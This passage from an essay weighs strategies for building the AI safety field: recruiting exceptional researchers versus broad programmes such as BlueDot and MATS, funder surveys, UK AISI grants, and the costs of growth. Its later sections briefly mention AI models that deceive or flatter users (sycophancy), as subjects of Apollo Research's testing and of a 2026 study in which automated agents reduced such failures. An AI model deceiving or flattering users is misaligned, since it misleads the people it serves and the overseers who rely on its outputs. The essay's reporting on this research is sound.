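Two LessWrong users later reviewed the post. One gave it −4 points, saying Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. This reviewer also repeated the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. The other gave it +4 and liked its account of why people avoid hard problems, but thought that researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the central problem. Even an organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth had praised as an exception, called research on debate vitally important. In Wentworth's model, Bob would stay in the field whether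 or not he was wasting his time, so the model can't be used to tell whether he is.

### The Von Neumann Symposium

Segerie objected that people had already tried something like Wentworth's plan without success. According to the seminar series AI-Phi, he heads the French Center for AI Safety and founded ML4Good, a bootcamp for researchers. Around 2022 he had recruited people mainly for their intellect. He organised a "Von Neumann Symposium" on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. He sought out medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris, which he thought might have the world's highest concentration of future Nobel laureates.

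He said that the people who succeeded in AI safety in the long run were motivated, had good judgement, belonged to the effective altruism movement, had read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and were willing to share their work online. They were not the ones with the best academic records. ML4Good therefore scores its applicants on several qualities besides intelligence.

Segerie's experience is useful, but it doesn't show that ability matters little. He gave no figures for how many people he approached or how many stayed, and he had no comparison group. Everyone he invited was already extremely able, so differences in ability among them were small and would predict success less well than in the general population. Employers in the field may also prefer people who share its reading and social circle, in which case some of his predictors of success partly measure whether someone already fits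 in. Segerie acknowledged that his recruits may have been too young. Someone who replied to him, apparently a colleague, said that their organisations had never tried to recruit doctoral students, who would have been closer to what Wentworth wanted.

He also counted Aaronson as a failed attempt, though he admitted that this was a sample of one. Even if one in ten eminent recruits made an important contribution, a funder who recruited ten would have no successes about 35 per cent of the time.

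### Ngo and the early arrivals

Richard Ngo once worked at OpenAI and was involved early on in the course that BlueDot now runs. In late 2025 he explained on LessWrong why he had lost interest in recruiting many people and hoping that something good would come of it. At a gut level, he used to think that luck explained why some people were right about AI before most academics, and why entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk succeeded. He had come to believe that both groups were simply good, so large differences between people exist before the results are known as well as after. He planned to direct his outreach at the very best people from then on.

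Ngo also thought that organisers should stop softening their message. In his view, people who need a moderate version of the argument, or need to see that respectable people believe it, can seldom think clearly about AI risk, and the field is very short of clear thinking. A reader who agreed said that none of the latecomers whose work they most respected had needed any outreach. If so, targeted outreach makes little difference either, because the best people would come without it. But Ngo admitted that he had needed a lot of social proof, so a recruiter who followed his advice might have passed over him when he was younger. He also said he had learned much from being around exceptional people, including OpenAI's co-founders, though he called this luck and doubted that others could repeat it.

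Another reader had run about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023. The organiser could judge the understanding of at least half of them, and only two of those had grasped the core ideas of alignment. This fits Ngo's belief that good thinkers are rare. But the organiser wanted to explain the hard version of the problem to a wide audience, because picking out the best people takes a lot of resources and is prone to error, while spreading ideas can take very little.

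Ngo had the impression that the best thinkers in AI safety were still disproportionately those who arrived before about 2015, though he said his list relied on gossip and intuition. He was not sure why. Effective altruism might have attracted a different kind of person since then, or the founders might look brilliant because everyone else works within their ideas, in which case arriving early is weak evidence of ability. One reader suspected luck, because about a dozen people who had attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 now worked full time in AI safety, many more than from other colleges at that university. They had probably picked up the idea from one another.

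Someone else had worried about AI since reading a science fiction novel as a student in 1994, but went into cryptography, assuming that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem. Telling newcomers that the field wants only the very best could discourage more people who think this way.

### Attempts since 2025

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried to attract theorists with grants and well-chosen questions. Its Alignment Project began in 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. At Colbourn's price, that would have paid for four fellows for a year. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round instead awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

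The call for applications, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, asked for "the best and the brightest across many fields" and set out separate questions for each discipline. The disciplines included cryptography, complexity theory and game theory, according to Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. A complexity theorist could therefore start with a problem stated in familiar terms, which is close to what Aaronson had said it would take to recruit him. The project also had some of the prestige that Colbourn thought necessary, because its advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

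Yudkowsky feared that outsiders would have to find the real difficulties alone, but grant recipients can discuss their ideas with an alignment researcher at the institute. However, the recipients chose to apply, and a grant does not show that they are exceptional or will stay in the field. UK AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

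Jacob Tsimerman's institute is closer to what Colbourn had in mind. Its $10 million grant would have paid two of Colbourn's fellows for a year. Tsimerman can approach other leading mathematicians as a colleague and fellow medallist, which P. could not, and the institute gives them people to work with. They can check one another's proofs, but someone will still have to judge whether their theorems make any AI system safer.

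## What broad field-building has produced

Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, thinks that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to do direct work for life nearly doubles the impact of their own career. This multiplier argument depends on the persuader's own work not having been worth more, and on persuasion being feasible with people of similar ability. Bergal's evidence is mostly about persuasion, and she relies on her own and colleagues' judgement for the value of direct work. In 2021 she split her time between technical grants and capacity-building. She later moved to capacity-building full time, partly because she thought that team was several times as impactful, maybe ten times. She thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved considerably since then.

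If researchers' productivity has a heavy tail, the argument for recruiting does not apply to the most productive of them. Suppose that a researcher gives up one year of work to recruit someone who then works for 30 years and would not otherwise have joined. This increases total output if the recruit is more than a thirtieth as productive as the researcher. At σ = 2, a researcher at the 99th percentile produces about 105 times as much as the median one, and so should not give up a year for a median recruit. The same is true of only the top 4 or 5 per cent of researchers, and the rest should make the trade.

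Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was less sure than Bergal that many recent hires could start a good field-building organisation, but he thought those who could should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Bergal but put more emphasis on the recruiting that researchers can do alongside their research, which requires them to give up less than changing jobs would.

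If a few researchers contribute far more than the rest, that can also be a reason to recruit widely. 80,000 Hours says that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that few have the skills the employer needs and those few tend to get several offers. The second-best candidate is often much weaker than the best, so one more strong candidate is worth a lot. If nobody can identify strong candidates in advance, a programme that reaches twice as many people should find about twice as many of them. This holds only if the additional people are as promising as the original audience, and a programme that started at the best universities will probably find fewer strong candidates per thousand people as it expands.

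### What the funder's surveys found

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 242 people what had most helped them to do good, and 217 answered. They worked on or were interested in longtermist causes, which aim to improve the long-run future and include work on AI and biosecurity. The funder and its advisers had chosen people they expected to have especially valuable careers. It offered each person $200 to complete a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours.

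Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts mattered more than 100 times as much as the rest. Eli Rose reported a much flatter distribution in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Respondents rated 34 organisations, authors and discussion groups. Each got 1 point from anyone it had slightly helped, 3 from anyone it had helped and 10 from anyone it had helped a lot, and lost points for harm. The highest score was about 40 times the lowest, and none got more than 10 per cent of the points.

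This is some evidence against relying on only one or two programmes. It is weaker than it looks, because the 10-point limit hides very large effects on individuals, and the funder already considered most of the 34 influences important. The scores also don't account for cost. An influence with a fortieth of another's points may have been the better use of money if it cost a hundredth as much.

The funder and its advisers also estimated how valuable each respondent's career would be and weighted the answers accordingly. Most respondents got weights below 100 and a few got much larger ones. The weighted results differed only moderately from the unweighted ones, though they should have differed greatly if the most promising people had entered the field by a separate route. Whatever had helped many people had usually also helped those with the highest weights. OpenAI was the clearest exception,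 because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. The weights were rough guesses and tended to be higher for people who had been involved longer.

The results for local groups give more support to selective recruiting. Open Philanthropy reported that respondents mentioned 66 groups, but that those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 per cent of the points given to groups, or 53 per cent with the weights. A funder could reasonably conclude that it should look where able students already gather. However, these groups were older than many others, and a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Such people might have entered the field without a group.

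The funder repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people. Bergal reports that, in response to an open-ended question, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation her team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. University groups were named most often (25 per cent), followed by 80,000 Hours (20 per cent) and effective altruism conferences (12 per cent). Only six people named MATS, and five named the online course that BlueDot now runs. Both were new at the time, and the survey mostly covered events from 2020 to 2022, so these low numbers are poor evidence about either programme today.

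Neither survey can show how many respondents would have entered the field anyway. Rose warned that the 2020 data came mainly from success stories. If 60 per cent of the people who entered the field had been through a funded programme, but so had 60 per cent of equally able and interested people who did not enter, the programmes would have made no difference. The funder had no such comparison group. It also found some of the 2023 respondents through field-building organisations. People who know a funder is asking may also think first of what it funds.

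People are not very consistent about what influenced them, either. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents to the 2020 survey. About a fifth had named an organisation, author or group as a top influence when answering freely, but preferred a different one when they saw a list.

Bergal also asked several people to tell their stories, and says she cherry-picked them. Neel Nanda, who now does research at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try AI safety without being certain about it, and connected him with people in the field. He still nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before deciding to spend a year on internships instead. But he had been reading LessWrong since he was about 14 and already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to. His story makes it believable that ordinary careers advice can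 affect a very able person's choice, as Bergal's second premise requires, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### BlueDot and the value of 100 careers

80,000 Hours estimates the counterfactual effect of BlueDot Impact. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of its seven staff.

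The 10 per cent is an assumption, but the conclusion holds even at 1 per cent, which would still mean BlueDot had added about 10 careers. The 1,000 figure is harder to accept. The same guide puts the whole field at just over a thousand people in 2025, and BlueDot's former students can hardly make up nearly all of it. Either the field has grown very quickly since, or BlueDot counts many jobs that the estimate leaves out. Some students may also have worked in AI safety before they took a course.

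80,000 Hours acknowledges that some alumni will leave the field and others will join later. A course may also bring forward the entry of someone who would have joined anyway. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had made her take it seriously about six months sooner. If 100 people each start six months early, the field gains 50 years of work, compared with 1,000 years if 100 people who would never have joined each stay for ten years.

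Even a reliable count of careers would not settle the dispute about exceptional people, because it leaves out who the additional 100 are. Using the log-normal model again, their combined output would be equal to that of this many average researchers:

| The 100 additional people | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of researchers, on average | 100 | 100 |
| A random sample that happens to include nobody from the top 1% | 92 | 63 |
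| All at the median | 61 | 14 |

A researcher in the top 1 per cent is worth about 9 average researchers at σ = 1 and about 37 at σ = 2. If BlueDot mainly adds people near the median, its 100 careers are worth more than six top researchers at σ = 1, but less than half of one at σ = 2. A random sample of 100 researchers has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one from the top 1 per cent.

Those who favour concentrating on exceptional people would expect the additional 100 to be weaker than the rest, reasoning that the best would have come anyway. The weighted results from 2020 are some evidence against this. To test it properly, BlueDot would need to find out what its strongest alumni would have done without the course.

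### MATS

MATS falls between the two strategies. It trains far more people than anyone has tried to recruit from among Fields Medallists, but turns most applicants away. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. An AI system screened out those who clearly fell short, and about 600 reached the last stage, where mentors ranked them. MATS made roughly 120 offers, or about 1 for every 18 applicants.

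By December 2026, MATS reported that 75 per cent of the alumni who had finished before that year were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier in the year, it had reported 80 per cent for those who graduated before 2025. These figures cover different groups, so the lower one does not necessarily mean that outcomes are getting worse. By December, MATS had also counted more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations in total. Earlier in 2026, it said that 10 per cent of its 527 alumni had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active.

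People who can win a MATS place over 17 other applicants would often have done well without it. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said the program had improved their research or technical skills and 30 said it had strengthened their CVs. Better skills add to what the field can do. Stronger CVs can also help, by showing employers which candidate to choose, but they may only change which of two good candidates gets a job. MATS could learn more about its effect by comparing the later careers of finalists it narrowly rejected with those of finalists it narrowly accepted.

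In some cases the programme's effect seems to have been large. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its research plan and met some of his first colleagues. He had already been preparing for AI safety work for years and had a grant, but he had not yet shown that he could found an organisation, and a search based on prizes or publications would probably have missed him. If a few alumni like him account for most of what MATS has achieved, the average alumnus is a poor guide to the programme's value.

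Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He found it very unclear which was better, but called MATS "at the very least competitive" and was glad it had helped to produce a huge amount of research. He said that a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days had been badly wrong. His praise carries some weight because he heads Redwood, though the two organisations are not really rivals, since Redwood hosts MATS fellows and has hired some of them.

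### The costs of growth

Some critics worry that field-building supplies staff to the companies that are racing to build more powerful AI. In a survey that MATS published in 2024, 49 per cent of alumni had jobs or internships in alignment or control, another 29 per cent did independent alignment research, and 1.4 per cent, or one person out of 72, worked on capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. MATS later added that two more alumni with capabilities jobs had answered too late to be included. In the discussion of Bergal's post, someone from MATS said its longer-term career data showed eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, compared with 35 to 1 in the survey.

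Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does. The person from MATS guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, and thought 10 was also a reasonable guess, because far more people already work on capabilities and one more makes less difference there. On either guess, MATS does much more good than harm. Another reader objected that some alignment research mainly makes today's systems more useful, which could speed up the race without making later systems safe. If so, some of the eight should be counted as capabilities researchers.

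A harsher critic argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of early efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously, and that field-building has probably done great net harm if they are counted among its results. Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for these companies should also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk. She thought that if neither the companies nor the movement existed, the world would face the same dangers not much later and with less awareness of them. She also expects field-building to speed up AI much less from now on, because so much money and talent goes into AI for other reasons. That seems right, so the harm done by founding the companies, however large, is a weak argument against a new fellowship.

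Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, found it plausible but not obvious that field-building's net effect so far has been negative. He objected to treating it as one thing, since he thinks some of it is predictably extremely good and some predictably extremely bad. He roughly judges programmes by where their participants end up. He supports those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately, and opposes those that send people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. By this test, a safety job at an AI company might count against a programme, although MATS presumably includes such jobs among its eight. Abler people can do more good or more harm, so a selective programme that sends brilliant people to the wrong places could do more harm than a broad one.

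Growth can also dilute the ideas. Bergal accepts that field-builders sometimes misrepresent them to broad audiences or put off people who would have been sympathetic, and can give influence to people who make the field worse. She mentions FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried as one of the substantial negatives. 80,000 Hours thinks a bad first impression seldom drives anyone away for good, but admits it is hard to survey people who never got involved. It also says the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. This is close to Richard Ngo's reason for no longer softening the message. The funder's surveys would have missed this problem, since people who left in disgust did not receive invitations.

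Mentors are in short supply. MATS uses about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Roughly 2,000 research fellows are expected in 2026, and giving each of them one hour a week with a senior person for 12 weeks would take 24,000 hours. Divided among the 600 or so technical researchers of 2025, that is one working week each. At five hours a week per fellow, it would be five weeks each, and more in practice because only a minority are experienced enough to supervise. The field can provide light supervision on this scale, but close supervision would take up a good part of its senior researchers' year.

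The balance between research and other work looks worse. Only about 300 fellows are training for anything besides research. IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos runs a fellowship meant to help people build university groups, but most of its participants have gone into research instead. *AI safety undervalues founders* attributes such choices partly to a culture that admires "lone genius" contributions more than building organisations. If so, talk of exceptional researchers may be adding to the surplus of research trainees. MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

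### Recruiting when AI does research

A reader of Bergal's post guessed that about half the people who began studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The reader expected AI to surpass top human experts around 2028 and would already be putting less effort into introductory programmes.

Another reader answered that very little of the field's impact comes from research. In this reader's view, most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening and what is at stake, and some from building tools that could help governments or companies coordinate. The first reader agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications. But newcomers who can't contribute to research will find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators, and someone who manages a group of AI agents may lose that job to another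 agent if they know too little about AI safety.

Bergal thinks field-building can still help if little time is left, because she has often seen people, even some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. But respondents to the 2020 survey had often taken two to four years from first hearing about effective altruism or related ideas to becoming involved enough for the funder's advisers to recommend them. At that pace, many students who first hear of AI safety today would become useful only after 2028. Mid-career professionals may need less time, and Bergal lists programmes for them among the projects she would like to see.

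In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, which suggests that on this kind of problem agents have overtaken experienced researchers as well as newcomers.

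But someone had already identified these failures and worked out how to measure them. Training hundreds of people to fix known faults in small models now looks like poor value. People who can find unmeasured faults, or judge whether a fix will still work in a far more capable system, may become more valuable because each can direct many agents. Differences in judgement would then produce larger differences in output, which would strengthen the case for being selective about researchers. The case for recruiting managers, policy staff and organisers, whom the field was already struggling to find, would change much less.
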